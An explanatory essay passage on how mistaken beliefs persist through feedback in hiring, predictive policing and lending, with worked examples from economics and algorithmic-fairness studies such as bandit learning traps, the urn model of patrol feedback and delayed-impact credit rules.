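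Paying minority workers a bonus for getting a good job is usually safer than imposing a quota or paying employers to hire them, both of which can backfire. The bonus makes training more attractive whatever standard employers use. But if employers hire nobody from the group, as in the first example, no worker expects to collect the bonus, so it has no effect. Coate and Loury suggest that a quota may then be the only way to make progress.

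### Employers who stop sampling

A false belief about a group can also last when workers do not respond to it at all. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, keep workers' skills fixed and treat hiring as a multi-armed bandit. This is a problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the payoff of that option only. Firms arrive one after another, and each hires one person and leaves. Every candidate has a score, which stands for grades, references and the like, and

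skill = score × weight for the candidate's group + luck

Firms see the scores but do not know the weights. They estimate a separate weight for each group from a shared record of everyone hired so far, then hire the candidate with the highest predicted skill. Estimating the weights separately is a sensible precaution, since a reference letter may mean different things for different groups. But in the model the true weights are the same for every group, so any lasting difference between the estimates is a mistake.

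Suppose the true weight is 1 for both groups, but a few unlucky hires have left firms with an estimate of 0.4 for the minority. Suppose also that scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, as in Komiyama and Noda's simulations. A minority candidate with a score of 5 then has a predicted skill of 2. If there is one majority candidate, that person scores below 2 about 31% of the time. The minority candidate then gets the job, and the firms' estimate may improve. With ten majority candidates, all of them score below 2 only about once in 130,000 rounds. Firms therefore hardly ever hire from the minority, and the estimate stays near 0.4.

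Komiyama and Noda prove a general version of this. They measure *regret*, the total skill that firms lose by not hiring the best available candidate. When each job has one candidate from each group, regret after N hires grows at most roughly in proportion to √N, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. It shrinks faster when candidates vary more, because the majority candidate is then weak more often. But when one minority candidate competes with more than log₂ N majority candidates for each job, firms have a substantial chance of never hiring from the minority again, and expected regret grows in proportion to N.

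The paper calls the imbalance needed slight, but the condition in its proof amounts to ten to one for 1,000 hires and twenty to one for a million. In simulations with two minority candidates per round, the trap was rare with two majority candidates and became more common as that number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic literature, calls this kind of outcome a "learning trap". The firms' mistaken belief is self-confirming because a few more minority hires would expose the mistake, but no firm has a reason to make them, since it would pay for the experiment and later firms would benefit. In Toma City, the groups were all equally good, so learners lost nothing by neglecting some of them. Here individual candidates vary, so firms that ignore the only minority candidate in a pool of eleven miss the best person in one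 round out of eleven.

### Upper confidence bounds and interview rules

One standard remedy is to choose the option with the highest *upper confidence bound*, or UCB, which is the top of the range in which the option's true value probably lies. Suppose a firm has hired 400 people from one group, of whom 60% did well, and ten from another, of whom 40% did well. A simple 95% range puts the upper bound at 65% for the first group and 70% for the second, so under this rule the firm should hire from the second. The firm expects a worse result from that group, but has hired so few people from it that the group might actually be better.

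The bound falls as evidence accumulates. If the second group's success rate stays at 40%, its upper bound drops to the first group's after about 15 hires in all, and the firm goes back to hiring from the first group. If the early results were bad luck, the estimate rises and the firm keeps hiring from both. The method therefore limits how long a firm keeps hiring from a group that really is worse.

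Firms that hire only once will not follow this rule unless someone pays them to. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy equal to the difference between a candidate's upper bound and ordinary estimate. The total subsidy grows roughly with √N, so quadrupling the number of hires about doubles it. They also propose a cheaper version that ends the subsidy for a group once firms know enough about it. After that, ordinary variation between candidates leads to enough minority hires to keep the estimates accurate, and the total subsidy hardly grows with N.

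Ending a hiring subsidy too early is risky. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created discrimination in a simple laboratory labour market and then subsidised firms for hiring from the disfavoured group. Subsidies of different sizes and lengths all practically eliminated the discrimination. But Komiyama and Noda conclude from this line of experiments that the gains are short-lived if the subsidy ends before people's beliefs change. Their own rule bases the end of the subsidy on the amount of data instead of a date.

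The Rooney Rule, which needs no subsidy, requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate for each opening. The National Football League introduced it, and companies such as Amazon and Facebook later adopted some form of it. In Komiyama and Noda's version, firms interview two finalists and learn something extra about each. Without the rule, both finalists can come from the majority every time, and the trap remains. With it, a minority finalist sometimes interviews well enough to be hired despite a low initial estimate, which gives the firm better data on minority workers. The rule works well only if interviews are informative.

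The rule also has a lasting drawback. When there are many majority candidates, the second best of them is often stronger than the best minority candidate, but the rule denies that person an interview. Firms would lose out in this way even if their beliefs were perfectly accurate. In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule produced more regret than no rule at all. Dropping it after 100 rounds gave less regret and fairer hiring.

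### Managers whose first hires went badly

In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms share everything they learn. Lepage's *Experience-Based Discrimination* (2024) studies employers who learn from their own hires and are uncertain about only one of two groups. This produces the hot stove effect, in which further hiring corrects the optimism created by good first hires, but the pessimism created by bad ones lasts. An earlier draft, *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market* (2020), showed that this happens even to employers who maximise profit and update their beliefs correctly, because their best policy is to hire from the group only while their estimate of it stays above a cutoff.

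In Lepage's model, employers already know one group well, much as the nurse knows what the staffing office will give her, so the errors that last are all against the other group. These errors do not cancel out, unlike those of nurses who learned separately about two wards. This could explain why many employers share a prejudice even if none of them has heard a stereotype. The behaviour of employers in an experimental labour market matched the model's main predictions.

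Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the same pattern in the records of a large American retailer, which cover about a million workers and more than 27,000 managers in over 4,000 stores from 2009 to 2016. Department managers chose their own staff. Because turnover was high and costly, Benson and Lepage counted a hire who left quickly as a bad experience and one who stayed unusually long as a good one. They compared managers' hiring over time within the same store to separate the effect of experience from differences in local applicants.

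Bad experiences with Black workers led managers to hire fewer Black workers, and the effects of early ones lasted especially long. Managers' first experiences alone reduced later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 people a year across the company. Yet managers had good and bad experiences about as often with Black hires as with white ones. The effect was larger for less experienced managers and in areas with fewer Black residents. Managers did not seem to respond to the experiences of other managers in their store.

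Benson and Lepage found some evidence in the records against the explanation that prejudiced managers treat Black workers badly and so cause them to leave. If that were the cause, these managers should take longer than others to hire their first Black worker, and should keep having bad experiences with Black hires. Neither was true. Managers who had had a bad experience with a Black worker were less likely to have one with later Black hires, which suggests that they had begun to demand more of Black applicants. Benson and Lepage do not claim that managers started without prejudice, only that prior prejudice does not explain this pattern.

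This is the closest that field evidence comes to the nurse's story, but the records show only whom managers hired, not what they believed. A manager might avoid a group after a bad experience out of discomfort or habit, as Allidina and Cunningham's participants seemed to do, without expecting its members to perform worse.

### A résumé screen with an exploration bonus

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested whether an algorithm that explores would choose different people from one that only predicts. They used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read the applications online and invited about 5% of applicants to a first interview. The company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

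Both algorithms had to choose as many people for interview as the recruiters did. They started from the records of the 2,617 applicants the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. A standard statistical method (logistic regression with a penalty that drops unhelpful variables) learned from these records to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Its inputs included education, work history, race and gender. Its predictions were modestly accurate. Given one interviewed applicant who was hired and one who was not, it ranked the hired applicant higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

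The first algorithm, which Li and colleagues call supervised learning, chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The second, a UCB algorithm, added a bonus for being unusual:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × distance from past interviewees

For a single characteristic, the distance is the applicant's difference from the average, divided by the square root of the sum of squared differences in the training data. Suppose 2% of the 2,617 people had some qualification and it was the only characteristic considered. An applicant with it would get a bonus of about 0.27, and one without it less than 0.01. The bonus would shrink as more people with the qualification entered the data. The algorithm was not programmed to increase diversity. Its actual formula combines all of an applicant's characteristics, so a rare degree can earn a bonus just as a rare background can.

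Li and colleagues then ran both algorithms on the 39,947 applications from January 2018 onwards, adding new outcomes to the training data after every 100 applicants.

| Who made the choice | White | Asian | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 29% | 58% | 13% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters | 34% | 57% | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 40% | 56% | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
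| UCB algorithm | 33% | 43% | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both algorithms appear to choose people whom the company is much more likely to hire. But supervised learning cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while the UCB algorithm more than doubled it.

Li and colleagues also tried hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB algorithm. The Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the quality of the algorithm's choices declined only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Many of these applicants are Asian, so being Asian had lowered an applicant's bonus. With race and ethnicity hidden, Asian applicants' other characteristics looked more unusual.

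Another version kept supervised learning but required its choices to match the racial and ethnic mix of the applicants. Its estimated hire rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rule's rigidity, since the algorithm had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100 applicants, however many of them were strong. This differs from the danger that Coate and Loury identified, because a quota applied to old records cannot change whether anyone trains.

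### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The hire rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways, each with different weaknesses.

The simplest comparison looked only at applicants whom the company interviewed. Li and colleagues built a model that imitated the recruiters' preferences and compared its rankings with those of the algorithms. The company had hired 17% of the applicants whom only the UCB algorithm ranked in the top half, and 6% of those whom only the recruiter model ranked there. Supervised learning did about equally well against the recruiter model. When the two algorithms disagreed, the company had hired 11% of the UCB algorithm's choices and 8% of supervised learning's. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it leaves out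 applicants who weren't interviewed, so it would be unfair to recruiters if their main skill were rejecting hopeless applicants.

To estimate outcomes for all applicants, Li and colleagues reweighted the outcomes of those who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed 5% of applicants with a certain profile, each interviewed applicant counts as 20. The figures of 32% and 27% come from this method. The method is valid only if recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. That is plausible here, since recruiters saw little beyond the online form, though they did see details such as the exact university.

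The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others, which made it possible to check this assumption. If recruiters could spot something that the data missed, the stricter ones should have ended up with better interviewees. They did not, which supports the reweighting.

Li and colleagues also used recruiters' leniency to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these, the company hired about 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. If that gap is real, following the scores in borderline cases would improve hiring, but the margin of error is wide enough that chance could easily produce it. This last method therefore adds little to the evidence on the quality of hires.

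The evidence is fairly strong that both algorithms beat the recruiters at picking people the company would hire, but that measure would carry over any prejudice among the interviewers. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 hires and promotion records for 233, and found no sign in them that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better workers.

The evidence that exploration corrected a false belief is much weaker. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months. Each algorithm could learn from the company's records only about applicants whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. Supervised learning, which selected few Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, had a hire rate at least as high as the UCB algorithm's. The real data therefore show that this company could have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic applicants with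 little or no loss of quality, but they don't show that supervised learning was stuck with a false belief about them.

In a simulation of such a mistake, Li and colleagues altered the data so that Black applicants improved steadily during 2018, until the company would hire every one it interviewed. The UCB algorithm adjusted quickly because it was already selecting some of them, while supervised learning eventually caught up but took much longer. The UCB algorithm gives a bonus to applicants whose selection would provide more information, but it does not guarantee any group a place. When the researchers made a minority group's applicants worse instead, the algorithm drastically cut the number it selected.

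### Competition and the cost of exploring

Economists have usually assumed that discrimination based on false beliefs will not last, because a better-informed rival could hire members of an undervalued group at low wages and take business from other employers. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) questions whether employers will correct such beliefs when doing so is profitable. In an online experiment, how employers responded to accurate information about the productivity of Black and white workers depended on their own implicit biases.

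The argument from competition fails most clearly when beliefs are self-fulfilling. In the pass-or-fail example, once nobody in the group trains, there are no undervalued workers for a rival to hire. A rival who hired those who passed the test would lose 1 on each. The rival would have to persuade workers in advance that it would reward training, which a dominant local employer might manage but a small one could not. Coate and Loury do not model employers who start with different beliefs. They add that even if competition wears down a stereotype in the long run, a policy could speed this up.

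Competition has a better chance against self-confirming beliefs, since the undervalued workers exist and rivals can hire them. A firm that makes thousands of hires and keeps the results to itself can recover the cost of a few experimental hires. Komiyama and Noda's firms cannot, because each hires once and everyone sees the result. But large employers can evidently go on making mistakes that their own records could reveal. The retailer's managers each relied on their own few hires, although the company had records of a million workers. At the Fortune 500 company, nine interviews in ten led to no hire, and the recruiters' favourites did no better than the rest.

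Exploration also has drawbacks, and the people who bear them are not always those who benefit. By the point estimates in *Hiring as Exploration*, the UCB algorithm would produce five fewer hires per 100 interviews than supervised learning, at least at first, and each interview takes skilled employees away from other work. Because the number of interviews was fixed, interviewing one applicant meant turning away another. Most of the places the algorithm reallocated came from Asian applicants, whose share was 14 percentage points lower than under the recruiters' choices. Using race to calculate the bonus may also be unlawful. Li and colleagues add that the gains could shrink if many firms competed for the same overlooked people.

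Keeping turnover low was an important part of a manager's job at the retailer, so a manager who hired someone from an unfamiliar group would bear the consequences if the hire failed, while the whole company could benefit from what the manager learned. Benson and Lepage suggest hiring algorithms that draw on many managers' experience. This would keep one manager's bad luck from deciding whom a department hires, but the pooled record would still contain only the people whom somebody had chosen to hire.

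## Police patrols sent where past incidents were recorded

An employer's records describe only the people it hired. Police records have a similar gap because officers discover offences mainly where they patrol. If a department uses its records to decide where to patrol next, a district that officers watched closely will look more criminal than one they ignored. Predictive policing forecasts crime from such records. Place-based systems forecast where crime will happen, while person-based systems score individuals. A place-based system needs no information about race, but in a segregated city a person's neighbourhood can be a close substitute for it.

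### An urn that decides where the officer goes

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as draws from an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, represented by red and black balls respectively. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident there, the department adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A next. Feedback is partial because nobody records what happened in the other area that day.

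Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first incident makes the balance two to one, so the next incident comes from the same area with probability 2/3. After two incidents, the three possible outcomes (both from A, both from B, or one from each) each have probability 1/3. For n incidents, any particular sequence with k from A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of k incidents from A is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n.

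A's count is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to n, and in the long run its share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. It ends above 80% a fifth of the time and below 20% another fifth, so 40% of the time one of the two identical areas gets more than 80% of the patrols.

The starting balls act as the department's prior. The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's long-run share averages 60% and ends within five points of 60% about two times in three. A large starting record makes extreme outcomes unlikely, but it preserves any existing imbalance, even one that came from earlier patrols when the areas have equal crime.

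Unlike the nurse, who received no more evidence about the surgical ward after giving up on it, the officer keeps visiting both areas. The department has the evidence but misreads it. Suppose the officer finds 80 incidents on 800 visits to A and 20 on 200 visits to B. The department sees four times as many incidents in A, although the rate is one per ten visits in both areas. The belief is therefore not self-confirming in the strict sense, because the department could refute it by dividing incidents by visits in its own files.

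### When one area has slightly more crime

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two areas' crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends all patrols to the area with more crime, regardless of early luck. In their example, the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B's correct share of patrols would be 11/21, or about 52%, but its actual share approaches 100% because each extra incident brings extra visits, which turn up more incidents.

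This can take a very long time. A rough calculation that ignores luck gives

B's count / B's starting count = (A's count / A's starting count)^1.1

If both areas start with 100 balls, B gets only about 61% of patrols by the time A has 10,000 balls. A's count would have to reach 3.5 billion times its starting size before B got 90%. When crime rates are this close, a real department's starting record and early luck would matter far more than the eventual outcome.

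The process speeds up when incident rates differ more between areas or when older data is dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimated true rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier area alone, although a share proportional to its incidents would have been 56.7%.

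Calls from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, their reports pull patrols towards the correct shares, while officers' discoveries pull them towards the busier area. The formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* gives the point where the two effects balance.

| Weight given to officers' discoveries | Busier area's share, 11% against 10% | Busier area's share, Oakland rates |
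|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Nine tenths | 62% | 78% |
| Half | 54% | 60% |
| None (the correct share) | 52% | 57% |

Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports cannot remove the loop, because any weight on discoveries leaves some error. But when reports and discoveries are weighted equally, the error is only one to three percentage points. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims or witnesses made about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene made about 6%, so the loop should be weak for crimes such as burglary. Drug possession usually has no victim to call the police, so the record depends much more on where officers look.

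### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to draw a second ball whenever the officer finds an incident, and to add a new ball only if the two draws differ in colour. If A gets 90% of patrols, this discards on average 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those found in B. If the areas have equal crime and the officer finds nine incidents in A and one in B, an average of 0.9 incidents from each area enters the record.

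A department could instead count every incident, but divide the count by the chance that the officer was there to see it. Nine incidents seen with a 0.9 chance count as ten, and so does one incident seen with a 0.1 chance. Li and colleagues reweighted interviewed applicants similarly, and survey statisticians call the method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Under either method, the estimate approaches the true ratio of crime. These corrections change only how much each discovery counts, whereas an exploration bonus would send the officer to neglected areas more often.

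If the record also includes residents' reports, the department should discount only the incidents that patrols discovered, because reports do not depend on patrols. It also has to give extra weight to reports from the unvisited area, to make up for the incidents that no patrol was there to discover.

A department can correct its data in this way without access to the inner workings of its software. Ensign and colleagues tested this on the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks:

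predicted rate = background rate + θω × (sum of e^(−ω × days since incident) over past incidents)

Here θ sets how much extra crime the model predicts after each incident, and ω sets how quickly that increase fades. If ω were 0.1, an incident would lose half its influence in about a week. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the correction, but stayed around the correct share when it was applied, though still with a good deal of noise.

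The correction assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime there at its true rate. If officers search people more readily in one area than in the other, dividing by visits leaves that bias in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if discovered and reported incidents do not track actual crime.

### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared police records of drug crime with an independent estimate of drug use. The estimate combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But in police records for 2010, two mostly non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about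 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. The simulated patrols had no effect on the records in this run. In a further run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. The algorithm then gave an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

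The police records and the health survey were real, but the researchers simulated the drug users' locations, the patrols and the extra crimes. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland's police had turned the technology down, so no officer followed these predictions. The researchers assumed the 20% increase, which practically guaranteed a widening gap. That run therefore shows how a loop could work, but not how strong it would be. There is better support for the finding that the records were already badly skewed and that the algorithm reproduced the skew.

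PredPol objected that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences to make predictions. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data. She said the Oakland records also included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer a comparison. She argued that any records that cover some places better than others would cause the same problem. She is right in principle, but the urn model suggests that the loop would be much weaker for crimes that victims report.

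Another objection is that the estimate places drug use at people's homes, but people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. The estimate is less reliable for the rest, which included dealing. Street dealing would have to be extremely concentrated to explain the whole 200-fold gap, but real differences in where people sell drugs may explain some of it.

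### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, studied officers who used predictions on patrol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and were encouraged to spend their uncommitted patrol time there. A random draw each day decided whether the map came from the type of algorithm PredPol used or from the division's crime analysts, and the officers did not know which they had. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The comparison covers 510 days across the three divisions.

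The table shows the published figures summed across the three divisions, after Brantingham and colleagues adjusted for an unequal number of days in one of them.

| | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 49%, 40%, 12% | 56%, 34%, 10% |
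| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more than twice as much reported crime. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did not lead to biased arrests under these conditions.

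Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher with the algorithm than with the analysts, but this result is much less certain than the one for whole divisions. A rough margin of error on the combined figures runs from two points lower to 17 points higher, so the trial could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The division totals are less informative, however, because only 3% of arrests happened inside the analysts' boxes and 6% inside the algorithm's.

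The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it could not detect a bias that both shared. It examined arrests but not stops and searches, although arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops rose while arrests did not, but they lacked the data to check.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The maps alternated at random within the same divisions, so incidents that officers found on the algorithm's days could enter the records used to make both kinds of map. A bias that built up over months would then have affected both sides of the comparison. A better test would assign whole districts to one method for a year or more and measure crime independently of the police.

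Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were its directors, as the published version of the trial discloses. Outside checks have been scarce because, according to the investigative news outlet The Markup (2021), vendors have not released the raw data independent researchers would need.

The trial and the Oakland simulation are compatible because they used different data. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system learns from arrests or from offences that officers can choose whether to pursue. A fair reading is that the trial found no sign of a large change in who was arrested when an algorithm trained on property crime replaced analysts. It did not show that either method was free of bias.

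Patrols can also lower an area's recorded crime by preventing crime. In Los Angeles, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. In a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, predictions brought no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* (2026). If patrols do deter crime, a heavily patrolled area will gradually look safer, which will weaken the belief that led police to patrol it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore without this effect, and warns that the bias could even reverse direction over longer runs.

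### Crimes that victims do not report

Using only residents' reports would stop patrols from adding to the record, but it would not make the record accurate. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this problem in Bogotá, Colombia, using rates from a survey of about 10,000 residents. Across the city's 19 urban districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

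The researchers simulated six years of crime at these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day, the model picked the 50 square kilometres with the highest predicted crime as "hot spots". A model trained on all crimes, reported or not, picked roughly the right number of hot spots in every district.

In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims reported the crime. Reports therefore came from about 23 per 1,000 residents. In Kennedy, fewer residents were victims (13%) but more of them reported it (28%), or about 36 per 1,000 residents. The model trained on reports predicted 20.4% as many hot spots as there really were in Usaquén and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, a place needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag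 it.

Akpinar and colleagues found that correcting for unreported crime by dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong places within the district. The correction scales every prediction in a district by the same number, so a street where nobody happened to report a crime still looks safe. To fix this, a department would need separate surveys for hundreds of small areas.

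This error can occur without a feedback loop, and it can harm a neighbourhood by leaving it with too few patrols. It is also hard to predict which groups it will affect. In American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial pairings. Reporting was not consistently lower in poorer neighbourhoods. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites a study in which the link between poverty and lower reporting held only for male residents.

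According to the same review of research, people are more willing to report crime if they see the police as just and legitimate. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce reporting and make a district look safer than it is. A drop in reporting would be hard to spot in police data. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. According to the paper, however, an unusual record does not prove that crimes are missing from the data.

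### Systems in use and what European law bans

Several Californian cities besides Oakland rejected or abandoned place-based prediction. Motherboard reports that Richmond cancelled its PredPol contract and that Milpitas had ended its own in 2014. Police in several EU countries have adopted some form of predictive policing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

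Person-based systems attribute a trait, future criminality, to people who may have done nothing to show it. Lum and Isaac describe Chicago's "heat list" of about 400 people whom the police department expected to be involved in violent crime. In 2013, a police commander visited one of them, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, to warn him against committing further crimes.

More recent systems use a wider range of data. The news site 404 Media found that US Border Patrol units analyse financial activity and other data to choose drivers for local police to stop, although the drivers are not suspected of a specific crime. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried the finding in September 2026. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to change OxRec, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, or stop using it. The service had used it about 44,000 times a year, and an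 investigation found it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not apply when a system supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

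The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system can fall outside the ban if it also uses other information that is real, substantial and meaningful. The ban can apply to private companies that do police work or have a legal duty to screen people for crime. It does not cover predictions of administrative offences, most assessments of companies, or systems used exclusively for national security.

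The ban also does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, unless the system uses location data to profile a person, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* explains. The urn model, the Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial all concern place-based prediction, so the ban would not apply to any of them. It would probably cover a list like Chicago's if police relied on the scores alone.

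The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

Systems that assess a person's risk of offending but are not banned count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight. A map of boxes does not assess anyone, so it is doubtful that it belongs in this category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. It also lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, so some police systems may have longer.

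## Lenders under fairness rules that are applied year after year

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, whereas police hear from victims even in districts they seldom patrol. The bank can therefore keep a false belief that members of some group are bad risks. Researchers have proposed many rules to make such decisions fair, usually considering only a single round of decisions. Over several rounds, a rule that makes the bank lend to people it would otherwise refuse also shows it whether they repay, which could correct a false belief. But if the belief was true, the same rule can leave people with debts they cannot repay.

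### Two fairness rules and two break-even points

*Demographic parity* requires a bank to lend to the same share of applicants in each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to lend to the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. If 90% of majority applicants who would repay get loans, 90% of minority applicants who would repay must get them too, but the overall lending rates can differ. Under either rule, the bank makes as much profit as the rule allows.

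Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether these rules leave a disadvantaged group better off afterwards. In their model, every applicant has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. A borrower's score rises after repaying a loan and falls after a default, while the score of someone the bank refuses stays the same. In their main example, the bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The borrower's score rises by 75 points or falls by 150. If the chance of repayment is p, the averages are

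bank's gain = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

change in borrower's score = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The bank therefore breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%, and the borrower at 67%.

| Chance of repayment | Bank's average gain | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.50 | +52.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.8 |
| 67% | −0.67 | 0 |
| 60% | −1.00 | −15 |
| 50% | −1.50 | −37.5 |

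On average, a loan to someone with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying helps the borrower but loses the bank money, so a bank that maximises profit refuses people whom a loan would probably help. Below 67%, both sides lose on average. Even among borrowers with a 75% chance of repaying, a quarter will default and lose 150 points. The score changes are assumptions, and they leave out a loan's other effects, such as letting someone buy a car to get to work.

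### The outcome curve

An *outcome curve* shows how a group's average score changes as the bank lends to more of its members, starting with those most likely to repay. It typically rises at first, peaks when the next borrower would have a 67% chance of repaying, and then falls, eventually below zero. When the curve is below zero, lending has lowered the group's average score, which Liu and colleagues call "active harm".

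A made-up example shows where each rule puts a bank on this curve. Suppose a minority of 100 people consists of five bands of 20, with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 60%, 20% and 5%. In a majority of 900 people, 720 have a 90% chance of repaying and 180 have a 40% chance. The gains and losses are those in Liu and colleagues' example.

| Share of minority given loans | Average score change in minority | Bank's total profit | When the bank chooses this |
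|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | 370 | No fairness rule |
| 40% | +14.3 | 365 | Best for the minority's scores |
| 60% | +11.3 | 345 | Equal opportunity |
| 80% | −9.8 | 285 | Demographic parity |

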